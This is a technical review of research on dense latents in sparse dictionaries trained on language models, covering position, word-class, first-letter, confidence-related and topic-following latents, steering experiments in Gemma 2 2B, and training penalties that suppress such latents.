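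The neurons are part of the language model, so they can't be artifacts of dictionary training, such as the effects of an L1 penalty or a badly placed decoder bias. Because they recur, they are also unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find them, because GPT-2 could have learned the same outputs directly in its position vectors.

The neurons are stronger evidence for position latents in GPT-2 than in Gemma, because GPT-2's first MLP layers receive the position vector almost unchanged, whereas Gemma first has to compute position through attention. The neurons also track only position in the text as a whole. Sun and colleagues believe they were the first to find latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph.

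*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that setting the outputs of shared neurons to zero changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, particularly when the neurons were in early layers. Doing the same to all other neurons had little effect. This is some evidence that GPT-2 relies on shared neurons, but position neurons are only one of several types of shared neuron, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

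### Does the model use its position signal?

Sun and colleagues didn't remove or change the position latents to see whether the model's predictions depend on them. Experiments on other models have tested related signals.

The clearest result concerns line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues set the directions that encode the character count to zero in one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This greatly affected the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They then took a 42-character line and replaced the count in the activations with other values. Changing it within six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the character count to decide when to break lines. However, the intervention acted on a whole subspace, so it doesn't show that each of the ten latents matches something separate in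 the model.

Position in the text also affects attention. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged residual vectors over 2,000 random strings and looked for single coordinates whose values change steadily with position. They found such coordinates in most layers of the models they examined, including models with rotary position embeddings. They then gave Mistral 7B a list of 50 entries and subtracted a fixed amount from one coordinate on the tokens of a single entry, which made the model attend much more to that entry.

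They also changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of one entry could no longer attend to the earlier text. Attention to the entry increased in layers 15 to 20, where the mask and the rotations were unchanged, so the effect must have travelled through the residual stream. Yu and colleagues interpret this effect as a change in the position signal, although the altered mask also removed other information about the earlier text.

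Ruscio and colleagues got a much weaker result when they removed a direction instead of pushing along it. In Llama 3.2 1B, they projected out the direction that best predicts position, and the absolute-position signal in the attention scores fell by only 3%. The residual stream accounts for about 18% of that signal in this model, and the causal mask for the rest, so removing the direction eliminated perhaps a sixth of the residual stream's contribution. They conclude that the signal is spread over many directions. This is compatible with the Mistral result, because a large push along one direction can affect attention even if the model normally uses several.

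Some directions appear to encode a position-like quantity that the model uses, but changing them has no specific effect on its predictions. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) used texts that switch between languages on a fixed schedule. The predictions of all ten models reflected the schedule, and a probe could read the current place in the schedule from the activations. Shifting the activations along the corresponding direction changed the probe's reading, but it didn't consistently change the predictions more than an equally large shift along the direction for a different schedule. The models may use the information in a form that a probe for one direction wouldn't reveal.

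*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found units in Llama 2 13B Chat related to output length, and scaling them changed the length of the generated text. Output length is closely related to position, since producing text of a certain length presumably requires the model to track how much it has already written, but the experiment didn't isolate position.

None of these experiments tested the dense position latents of Gemma 2 2B. A direct test would remove the direction of latent 4341 from the residual stream and measure how much more this worsens the model's predictions of full stops than its predictions of other tokens. It would need a control that removes another dense direction with similar variance, since removing any large component is likely to worsen predictions somewhat.

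## Latents that track word class, punctuation and the next word's first letter

Every word has a grammatical class, just as it has a position. The class restricts what can follow, so a language model could benefit from tracking it at every token. Other dense latents in Gemma 2 2B relate to the spelling of the next token. A different kind of dictionary, trained on a Claude model, has dense latents for commas and line breaks.

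### Word class in the early layers

Sun and colleagues took 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose in which every word has a grammatical tag. They merged the detailed tags into about twenty categories, for example by combining singular and plural nouns. For each dense latent, they measured how well a category predicts whether the latent fires.

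Their measure was the AUC, short for "area under the curve". To see what it means, pick one random token on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks the first token higher, with a tie counting as half. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A word is either in a category or not, and for yes-or-no predictors like this, Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that the AUC reduces to a simple average. If $a$ is the share of firing tokens that belong to the category and $b$ is the share of non-firing tokens that do, then

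$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + (1-b)\right)$$

None of the original categories gave a high AUC for many latents. Verbs did poorly, as did articles, prepositions and conjunctions, while nouns and proper nouns together did better. Sun and colleagues then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group of "meaningful words", which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. They think this suggests that the model has a dense subspace tracking such words.

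An AUC of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Hinrichs, Smith and Waibel (2007), in *The part-of-speech-tagged 'Brown' corpora*, give word counts by which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up about 58% of the Brown Corpus. Sun and colleagues left out auxiliary verbs such as "have" and "must" and had a separate category for punctuation, so their share was probably closer to half. If it was exactly half, a latent with density 0.3 and an AUC of 0.8 would behave like this on 1,000 tokens:

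| | Latent fires | Latent doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meaningful words | 276 | 224 | 500 |
| Other tokens | 24 | 476 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The latent fires almost only on meaningful words, but it doesn't fire on 45% of them. Using word class to guess when it fires would give the right answer on 75% of tokens, while always guessing that it doesn't fire would give the right answer on 70%. Muschelli also warns that the AUC depends on how ties are counted. Most software gives half points for ties, and without them the AUC in this example would drop from 0.8 to 0.63.

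The test is also easier to pass for large categories. If meaningful words are half of all tokens, any latent that fires only on them has $a = 1$ and $b$ no higher than 0.5, so its AUC is at least 0.75, the cutoff Sun and colleagues used for meaningful-word latents. A dense latent of this kind could fire on a fifth of all meaningful words for a different reason and still pass, with an AUC of 0.78. One of their examples, latent 7507 in layer 3, fires selectively on proper nouns.

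Small categories have the opposite problem, because a latent that fires often can't score well on them. Conjunctions make up less than 6% of the words in the Brown Corpus. Even if a latent with density 0.3 fired on every conjunction, conjunctions would be at most a fifth of the tokens it fires on, and the AUC could not exceed about 0.6. For articles, the limit is about 0.69. Low scores for these classes are therefore weak evidence about whether the latent responds to them. Function words as a group are a fairer comparison, since articles, prepositions, conjunctions and determiners alone make up about a third of the corpus. Sun and colleagues found that this group didn't predict the latents as well as meaningful words did.

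That result is a little surprising because most dense latents have a partner pointing the opposite way, so we might expect the partner of a latent that fires on meaningful words to fire on function words. In layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words that carry much of the meaning, but its partner, latent 13092, fires on both function words, such as "the" and "in", and proper nouns. Sun and colleagues instead group proper nouns with the meaningful words. Perhaps the direction tracks something related to word class, such as how much a word adds to the meaning of the phrase.

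### A category chosen after the fact

Sun and colleagues introduced the broader group because the narrower ones had not worked. Twenty categories can be combined in about a million ways, and a search through enough of them would find one that fits almost any latent. Nothing suggests they ran such a search, and linguists have long distinguished content words from function words. But the AUC of 0.8 comes from the same latents that prompted the new grouping, so it doesn't test the grouping independently. An independent test would fix the category in advance and apply it to another model or corpus.

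A different corpus would also help because the Brown Corpus contains only edited texts published in 1961, with no web pages or computer code. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions latents that fire on numeric data, but numerals are only 1.4% of the words in the Brown Corpus. A latent that fired only on numerals couldn't be dense there, although it might be in a collection of financial tables.

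More recently, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that word class is highly recoverable from latent activations, and that memorising which words belong to which class doesn't account for this. The information was in compact groups of latents rather than one latent per class, and these groups varied a great deal from class to class. The result concerns dictionaries in general, so it doesn't show that the dense latents in Gemma carry the signal, but it makes it plausible that a dense latent which matches word class only loosely is one part of a larger representation.

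Neither study shows that a model uses these latents to predict the next word. A latent could follow word class closely because it tracks something correlated with word class, such as how common a word is. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a latent gets its meaning from the causal chain between the prompt and the model's output. The paper measures that output roughly by how likely the model is to produce a singular or a plural verb. By this standard, a latent that fires on plural nouns represents the plural only if it also affects which verb form comes next.

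Sun and colleagues seem to have had limited confidence in their word-class test too. When a latent passed the tests for two types, they assigned it to the type whose test they trusted more, and they ranked the test for meaningful words seventh of eight. Overlaps between this type and others were among the most common.

### First letters in the last layer

The letter latents rest on a test of a different kind, which uses only weights and no text. Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, so its residual vector goes through a final rescaling and then straight to the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns it into a score for every possible next token. To find out what a latent does to these scores, Sun and colleagues projected its decoder direction onto the vocabulary:

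$$c_i = d_i^{\top} W_U$$

The vector $c_i$ has one entry per token in the vocabulary. When the latent fires, it raises the scores of tokens with positive entries and lowers the scores of tokens with negative ones. A latent counted as a letter latent if at least 90% of the 100 tokens with the highest entries, or of the 100 with the lowest, began with the same character, ignoring any initial space.

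At layer 25, 114 latents met this criterion, and 21 of them were dense. Latent 15287 has a density of 0.16, and 98 of the 100 tokens on its list begin with R, including "RI", "rb" and "RS". Latent 30 has the same density, and 99 of the 100 tokens on its list begin with T. Other latents are narrower, such as latent 357, which affects tokens that begin with "br" and has a density of only 0.006.

These latents concern the next token because the scores they affect are scores for the next token. A latent can fire on the word "the" and raise the scores of tokens that begin with R, although "the" doesn't contain an R. Sun and colleagues contrast them with latents from earlier work that respond to the first letter of the *current* token.

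The 90% criterion is much harder to meet by chance than an AUC of 0.75. Even if a tenth of the vocabulary began with the same letter, a random list of 100 tokens would contain only about ten of them. The lists that meet the criterion are also unusually good evidence that a single dense latent can align with something specific, because a latent halfway between the directions for R and M would raise the scores of tokens starting with either letter and fail the test.

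The reason the latents fire so often is less clear. Seven of the dense ones, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, have densities that add up to 0.99, so on average about one of them is active per token. The latent for U fires on 11% of tokens, but far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U, so firing can't simply mean that the next word will start with that letter.

The letter signal may be a by-product of predicting particular words. Suppose the columns of $W_U$ for all tokens that begin with R share a component. To give "river" a high score, the model has to move the residual vector towards the column for "river", which also moves it towards the shared component. A dictionary could then learn a latent for R even if the model never computes the first letter as a separate step. Because several next words are usually plausible, the latent would fire much more often than words beginning with R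 appear. This would also fit the finding that letter latents are dense only in the last layer. But Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and some latents may be on the list because they suppress a letter rather than promote it.

In either case, a component along a letter direction necessarily changes the scores for that letter, because hardly anything happens to the residual vector after layer 25. We can't tell from the weights how large the change is in practice or whether it improves the predictions. For an early word-class latent, we would have to trace the effect through more than twenty layers.

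The letter latents also weaken the case for treating dense latents as a separate, defective group. The narrow latent for "br" and the broad ones for single letters have similar functions, but their densities differ by a factor of more than twenty. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting, in which dictionaries tend to replace a general latent with several more specific ones, and suggest that it depends on how common the letter combinations are.

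### The densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder

Even a large dictionary can have dense latents, although feature splitting might be expected to break them up. In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic published a short, preliminary note on the ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million, which their colleagues had trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had often assumed that such latents were noise, but they found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, many of them related to syntax or tokenisation. The densest latent fires on content words. Others fire on newlines, commas, tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence, and possible ends of sentences or clauses.

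Chen and Batson were somewhat surprised that these latents existed. With 30 million latents available, training could have replaced the one for commas with separate latents for commas in lists, commas before a quotation and so on. Because it didn't, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role, including the four they couldn't interpret. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the lack of splitting suggests only that splitting would not have reduced the training loss by much, which could also be true of a signal that no human would recognise. They also suggest that the four uninterpreted latents might together span a more interpretable subspace, which fits the finding that separate training runs recover the same dense subspace through different latents.

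The content-word latent gives the meaningful-word category some of the independent support it otherwise lacks, because it comes from a different model, company and kind of dictionary. Chen and Batson compared it with the latents for phrase-level meaning in Sun and colleagues' workshop paper, but found no clear counterparts for the other nine latents.

Some of the ten may not be dense by the usual threshold of 0.1. Commas make up about 5% of tokens in edited English prose, so the comma latent, number eight on the list, would be below that threshold if it fires only on commas. In that case this dictionary has very few dense latents, while a much smaller dictionary for Gemma's last layer has about a hundred.

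The interpretations also rely on people looking at passages where a latent fires, which can mislead them. Another note in the same Anthropic update describes a latent that seemed, from examples in one dataset, to be about making bombs. On more varied prompts, it fired more strongly on a username containing "bombay" than on "How to make a bomb".

### Why it matters that the dictionary predicts MLP outputs

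In a cross-layer transcoder like this one, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs from there on, as *Circuit Tracing Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* explains. Leaving out the biases, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, f_k(h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the residual vector at layer $k$ and $f_k$ holds the activations of the latents that read it.

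An ordinary dictionary has to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including leftover information that no later layer uses. In a transcoder, a dense latent reduces the error only if it helps predict what the MLPs add to the stream. The dense latents in Claude are therefore not just a consequence of reconstructing residual vectors, and they are some evidence that MLPs respond to commas and content words, or to something closely correlated with them. The language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B, many of which are dense in text written in their language, also came from MLP outputs.

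The different training goal could also explain why Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs. They concatenated each latent's decoder vectors for all MLP outputs and calculated the cosines between the results. The two latents most nearly opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a cosine of only −0.14. The latents for content words, newlines and commas were fairly similar to one another, with cosines of about 0.5, even though a token can't be both a comma and a content word.

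Like a residual stream dictionary, a transcoder may need two latents to read a signed quantity $z$, but the vectors it writes depend on how the MLP uses $z$. If the MLP outputs $|z|\,w$ for some vector $w$, the transcoder can predict this with one latent for positive $z$ and one for negative $z$. These latents have opposite encoder directions but the same decoder vector $w$, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is 1. Chen and Batson compared only decoder vectors, so some of their latents could still have opposite encoder directions.

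## Interventions on dense latents: prediction uncertainty and passage topic

To find out whether Gemma 2 2B uses its dense signals, Sun and colleagues intervened on two types of latent. One type, in the last layer, affects the confidence of the model's next-token prediction. The other, in the middle layers, fires on long stretches of text about one subject.

### Directions that barely change the token scores

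The unembedding matrix $W_U$ responds strongly to some directions of the residual stream and hardly at all to others. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ for which

$$W_U^{\top} u_j = s_j\, w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is a pattern of changes to the token scores, scaled to length 1, and the singular value $s_j$ is the size of the change. If $s_j$ is close to zero, even a large component along $u_j$ barely changes any of the scores. The directions with the smallest singular values form the near-nullspace of the matrix. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values in GPT-2 small drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. This surprised them because it means the model makes almost no use of about a dozen directions that could help tell tokens apart.

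A component in the near-nullspace can still affect the output through the final normalisation. Before the unembedding, Gemma divides the residual vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its length. If $v$ is the part of the vector that affects the scores and $n$ is the part in the near-nullspace, the scores are approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U^{\top} v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

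where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A larger $n$ makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks $v$ more and moves all the scores closer together. Suppose $v$ has length 3 and gives three tokens the scores 18, 9 and 0 before the division by length (leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$):

| Length of $n$ | Length of whole vector | Final scores | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
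| 0 | 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.6, 1.8, 0 | 83.8%, 13.9%, 2.3% | 0.51 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero if one token has all the probability. The ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same, but the top token's probability is lower.

The sign of the component matters only if its average isn't zero. If $n$ is normally 4 units long in one direction, adding 2 lengthens the whole vector to 6.7 and makes the top score 2.7, while subtracting 2 shortens the vector to 3.6 and makes the top score 5.0. If $n$ is normally zero, adding and subtracting 2 lengthen the vector equally. A pair of opposite latents can therefore represent higher and lower confidence only if the direction also has a sizeable constant component, which the decoder bias can supply.

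### Earlier findings about the near-nullspace

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, looked for long-range information that Meta's Llama 2 models might keep in this part of the stream, where it wouldn't interfere with the next prediction. Filtering out the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values made the 13B model much worse at predicting text, but mainly because it disrupted an attention sink, a token that attention heads attend to when no other token is useful. An early MLP layer produces this sink by writing a very long vector in these directions on the first token of each text. When Cancedda instead swapped the filtered components between texts, which leaves the first token unchanged, the sharp rise in loss disappeared. These directions could still affect confidence, because the swapped components have a typical length and so keep the final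 scaling roughly right.

Stolfo and colleagues found that role by studying neurons in the last MLP layer. Earlier researchers had noticed a few with unusually large output weights and almost no direct effect on the token scores, and named them entropy neurons. Training discourages large weights, so these neurons are presumably useful in some other way. In GPT-2 small, they write almost exclusively into the near-nullspace.

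To test whether the normalisation explains the effect of entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this with the normalisation's scale frozen at its original value. Freezing the scale substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. When a text repeats itself, entropy neurons make the model less certain that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

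Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also tested this mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing its varying scale with a constant, then briefly retrained them. Fixing any of the three main entropy neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without normalisation. That model was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons explain only part of this overconfidence. Ordinary retraining also weakened the neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

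Entropy neurons may do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons switched the model from one source to the other more often than disabling any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling all the token scores equally can't change which token ranks first, so if the model always outputs its top-ranked token, these neurons must also have some other effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, and concluded that the neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

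### Ablating the nullspace latents of Gemma 2 2B

Since the near-nullspace carries so much of the residual vector's length, Sun and colleagues expected some of a dictionary's latents to represent it. For each latent in the layer 25 dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the encoder direction's length that lies in the last ten singular directions. Only 0.4% of latents had a fraction above 0.2. Of these nullspace latents, 75% were dense, and those made up 40% of the dictionary's dense latents.

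The cutoff of 0.2 is about three times what we would expect from a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, but a latent at the cutoff still has only 4% of its squared length in the near-nullspace. There are also between 40 and 50 dense nullspace latents. Even if they all form opposite pairs, they lie along at least 20 lines, too many to all be independent in a ten-dimensional space. Many of these latents probably also reconstruct something else.

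The tokens on which nullspace latents fire have no obvious pattern. Their decoder directions mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training, whereas the letter latents in the same layer promote recognisable lists of tokens. A researcher who checked only which tokens activate a latent and which tokens it promotes, as is usual, would probably dismiss nullspace latents as noise.

Sun and colleagues therefore tested what these latents do, using those with a fraction above 0.3 and only one from each opposite pair. For each latent, they held the residual vector's component along the decoder direction constant at its value in the decoder bias, and measured how the entropy of Gemma's predictions changed on 10,000 tokens of web text. Some nullspace latents shifted the entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect.

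Ablating the direction that latent 14325 shares with its partner, latent 13748, lowered the entropy of Gemma's output, so the direction normally makes Gemma less certain. Freezing the normalisation's scale greatly reduced this change, as it did for entropy neurons. The combined activation of the two latents also correlated strongly with the output entropy. These results are good evidence that the direction affects Gemma's confidence, largely through the normalisation.

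But the random controls are rather weak. Fewer than 1% of the latents in this dictionary are dense, so a random sample of 50 would usually contain none or one. Removing a direction that rarely varies will have little effect, whatever it represents. A fairer control would remove other dense directions with the same variance. Removing any large component changes the vector's length and thus the entropy, so this control would show whether latent 14325 affects entropy more than other directions of its size. Sun and colleagues measured only the change in entropy, so their results don't show whether the ablation leaves the top token unchanged, as it mostly does for entropy neurons, or whether it makes Gemma's predictions worse.

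Some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these might track other signals, such as the attention sink. If so, the signal is probably left over from earlier layers, because no attention block comes after layer 25. Cancedda found that Llama 2 13B erases the sink vector in its last few layers. A dictionary would still have to reconstruct any remainder, so a latent could match a real signal that the model no longer uses. But the attention sink could explain a latent that is dense in long texts only if its signal appeared on many tokens besides the first.

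### Latents that follow a passage

In the middle layers, some dense latents fire on many tokens in a row, and position doesn't explain this. If a latent with density 0.3 fired at random, its runs would average $1/(1-0.3)$, or about 1.4 tokens. Sun and colleagues compared actual run lengths with this baseline to find latents that fire in long blocks.

It makes sense that information about a passage would be dense. *Priors in Time* (2025) divides each activation into a part that the preceding context predicts and a part that is new. Following a common assumption in neuroscience, it treats the predictable part as dense and slow-changing, and the new part as sparse. The subject of a passage usually belongs to the predictable part.

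The apparent subjects of the latents in Gemma change from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its opposite partner, latent 2009, fired on discussion of the search for a buyer. In another text, latent 7541 fired on healthcare and latent 2009 on a press conference. Latent 15275 in layer 13 fired on children's mental health in one text and on a restaurant chain's promotions in another, while its partner fired on mentions of a podcast in the first and on financial measures in the second. Within a text, the active latent often switched when the main topic changed.

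Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. Explanations based on a single text were specific, such as references to a particular book series or band. When the examples came from five different texts, the explanations became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Sun and colleagues call latents like this one context-binding because they may represent whatever idea is current in the text. However, they note that explanations of any latent may fit one text too closely, so the loss of detail is weak evidence of context binding by itself.

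### The steering test

To test whether these directions influence what Gemma writes, Sun and colleagues gave it web texts of at least 400 tokens, each cut off after a line break. They recorded the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent of a pair had fired. Gemma then continued each text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer it, they removed the pair's subspace from the last token's residual vector and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked it unclear.

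They measured the share of flips that were correct. A flip occurs when the judgement of the steered continuation differs from that of the unsteered one, and it is correct if the new judgement matches the direction of steering. For example, if the unsteered continuation resembles the casino facts, a switch to the search for a buyer is correct under steering towards latent 2009 and incorrect under steering towards latent 7541. If steering only made the text more random, both kinds of flip should be about equally common, so about 50% of flips would be correct.

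For several pairs in the middle layers, the share was well above that, including 81.5% for the layer 13 pair with the podcast and 76.5% for one of the layer 12 pairs. Sun and colleagues reported only pairs with at least 40 flips and classified a pair as context-binding if more than 75% were correct. If flips were independent and the steering direction made no difference, a pair with 40 flips would pass this threshold about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the measure excludes continuations whose judgement didn't change, so a pair could score highly even if steering rarely had any effect.

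They then compared judgements based on examples from the same text with judgements based on examples from other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge found 2.4% to 5.1% of continuations unclear with examples from the same text and 53.1% to 79.8% unclear with examples from other texts.

Part of this gap would appear for almost any latent. A continuation of an article about a casino shares names and vocabulary with the rest of the article, so it will usually resemble one of two sets of phrases taken from that article. Phrases about healthcare and a press conference give the judge much less evidence. We would need to run the same comparison on ordinary sparse latents with known meanings to find out how much of the gap is specific to these pairs.

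Steering in both directions controls well for general disruption, and some dense pairs fell below the cutoff, so the procedure doesn't always succeed. But Sun and colleagues don't report steering along random directions of the same size, or along directions that separate the same two groups of phrases but don't match a latent. If those directions worked equally well, the result would reflect the difference between two parts of a text and would not be specific to dense latents.

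### A slot or a fixed property?

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may act as a register that marks which idea is currently active. Its meaning would depend on the text. In one text, the positive side might mark passages about the casino itself and the negative side passages about the sale, while in another text the two sides could mark other ideas. If tokens in the casino passages all have a positive component along this direction, adding a positive component to the current token could make attention heads match it with those tokens and retrieve their content. Steering would then bring back specific ideas from the text even though the direction itself contains nothing about casinos.

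The direction may instead represent a fixed property that is too abstract for people or a language model to name easily, which Sun and colleagues say is hard to rule out. In both texts described above, latent 7541 fired on what might be background information, and latent 2009 fired on something people were doing. Two examples are too few to support this interpretation, but they show how a fixed property could look like a changing topic. For example, steering towards "background" in an article about a casino would produce facts about the casino, because that is the background available.

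A variant of this reading follows from the problem of slanted axes. Gemma might represent topics as fixed positions in a space of many dimensions, with each pair measuring position along one line through that space. Casino facts and healthcare could then fall towards the same end of a line without sharing anything a reader would recognise.

No study appears to have repeated the steering test, but several have looked at related signals. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined signed latents, each of which replaces a pair of opposite latents. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for a latent's two sides, even though intervening on them had opposite effects on the model. Steering in opposite directions can therefore work even when no contrast in meaning can be named, so a high share of correct flips isn't evidence for a slot over an abstract property.

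Other results show that a model can carry topic information in fixed directions. Deng and colleagues found that removing the 24-dimensional dense component from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topic made almost no difference. A classifier that works across many texts needs each topic to have a similar representation in all of them. Topics wouldn't have one if each text assigned them to slots arbitrarily. This supports the view that topics have fixed positions in a topic space, at least for broad topics such as exam subjects. But the experiment removed the whole component, so individual pairs within it could still behave as slots.

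Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same layer. In ordinary dictionaries, they found that after a latent fires, later residual vectors remain aligned with its direction for some time. The alignment fades faster if the text consists of sentences from unrelated documents. They then trained a dictionary in which each latent has a memory,

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t$$

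where $a_t$ is its activation on the current token and $\lambda$ is learned separately for each latent. With $\lambda = 0.99$, half of an activation's contribution remains after 69 tokens. A simple classifier using only the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen with the help of subject labels. Luo and colleagues thus show that latents with fixed directions can follow a subject over long stretches, so long runs alone aren't evidence of a slot.

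*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Different latents switched on and off at the boundaries, as expected if each responds to a fixed range of subjects. But training had encouraged these latents to stay steady across neighbouring tokens, so they may not resemble those in an ordinary dictionary. Some also kept firing in later, unrelated passages. If dense latents in Gemma do the same, their activity on a passage could partly reflect the text before it, making it harder to identify which subjects they respond to.

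An experiment could distinguish the two readings directly by placing the same two passages in many different texts and varying their order. If the direction represents a fixed property, each passage should stay on its own side in most texts, but if the direction is a slot, a passage's side should depend on the rest of the text, such as which subject came first.

Researchers could also separate the two explanations by steering on prompts that contain neither passage. If the latent represents a fixed property, steering should push the continuations of many such prompts in a similar direction, though it may take a large sample to notice what they have in common. If the latent represents a slot, there is no earlier passage for it to refer to, so steering should have a weak or inconsistent effect.

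The strongest test would be to flip the sign of the pair's component on every token of the casino article except the last, then steer the last token towards latent 7541. If attention uses the direction to match the current token with earlier ones, Gemma should now write about the search for a buyer. If the direction has a fixed meaning that later layers read from the current token, Gemma should still write about the casino.

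## Training penalties that remove dense latents

Some researchers have tried to stop dense latents from forming. An L0 penalty can't do this because it doesn't depend on how firing densities are spread across latents, so they added a term to the training loss that penalizes each firing more heavily the more often that latent fires.

### A cost that grows with the square of density

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, described such a penalty in a 2025 post of informal research notes. It keeps the usual L0 term and adds a term for the squared density of each latent. If $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$ and $s$ is a scale that the researcher chooses, the penalty has the form

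$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{s}\right)$$

The first term dominates for latents much rarer than $s$, so their penalty is nearly the same as L0. The second term dominates for latents much denser than $s$. During training, the densities are estimated from the current batch of tokens.

With $s = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the same total number of firings can have very different costs:

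| Latents | L0 penalty | Penalty with squared term |
|---|---:|---:|
| One with density 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Four with density 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Forty with density 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

Replacing the single latent with four rarer ones reduces the penalty by 60%. Together, the four could fire on the same tokens as the original, one latent per token, and add the same vector to the reconstruction. The penalty can therefore lead a dictionary to split a dense latent even if this doesn't improve the reconstruction.

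The squared term also raises the threshold at which a latent should fire, because an extra firing adds $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/s)$ to the loss instead of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/2$ and half the squared distance as the error, the threshold is 1 under L0 and $\sqrt{1+2p_i/s}$ under the new penalty. For $s = 0.1$, the new threshold is about 1.1 at a density of 0.01 and 3 at a density of 0.4, so a dense latent loses its weaker firings first.

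Smith and colleagues also considered using the squared densities alone, which would remove the need to choose a scale. But the mean squared density equals the square of the mean density plus the variance, so this penalty pushes all latents towards the same density. Very rare latents would add almost no penalty when they fire, and the dictionary would end up with few rare latents as well as few dense ones. An older penalty, described in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), has a similar effect. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to push each unit's average activation towards a target. With a target of 0.01, the penalty for a unit that fires on one token in ten thousand is about half the penalty for one that fires on one token in ten.

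In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of JumpReLU's designers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 would remove dense latents, but had not checked this. L1 also gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than L0.

### Where the dense signal could have gone

Smith and colleagues tested their penalty on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents from scratch on chat data, using two values of the scale chosen to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. They also trained standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries for comparison.

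The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU dictionaries but still compared well with TopK and Gated ones. The rest of the density histogram changed little, particularly for one of the two scales.

The histogram could look unchanged even if dense latents had split, because the pieces would be too few to notice. In dictionaries of this size for the base version of Gemma 2 9B, at most 78 latents were dense. If these had an average density of 0.2, about 310 latents with density 0.05, or 0.24% of the dictionary, could take over all their firings.

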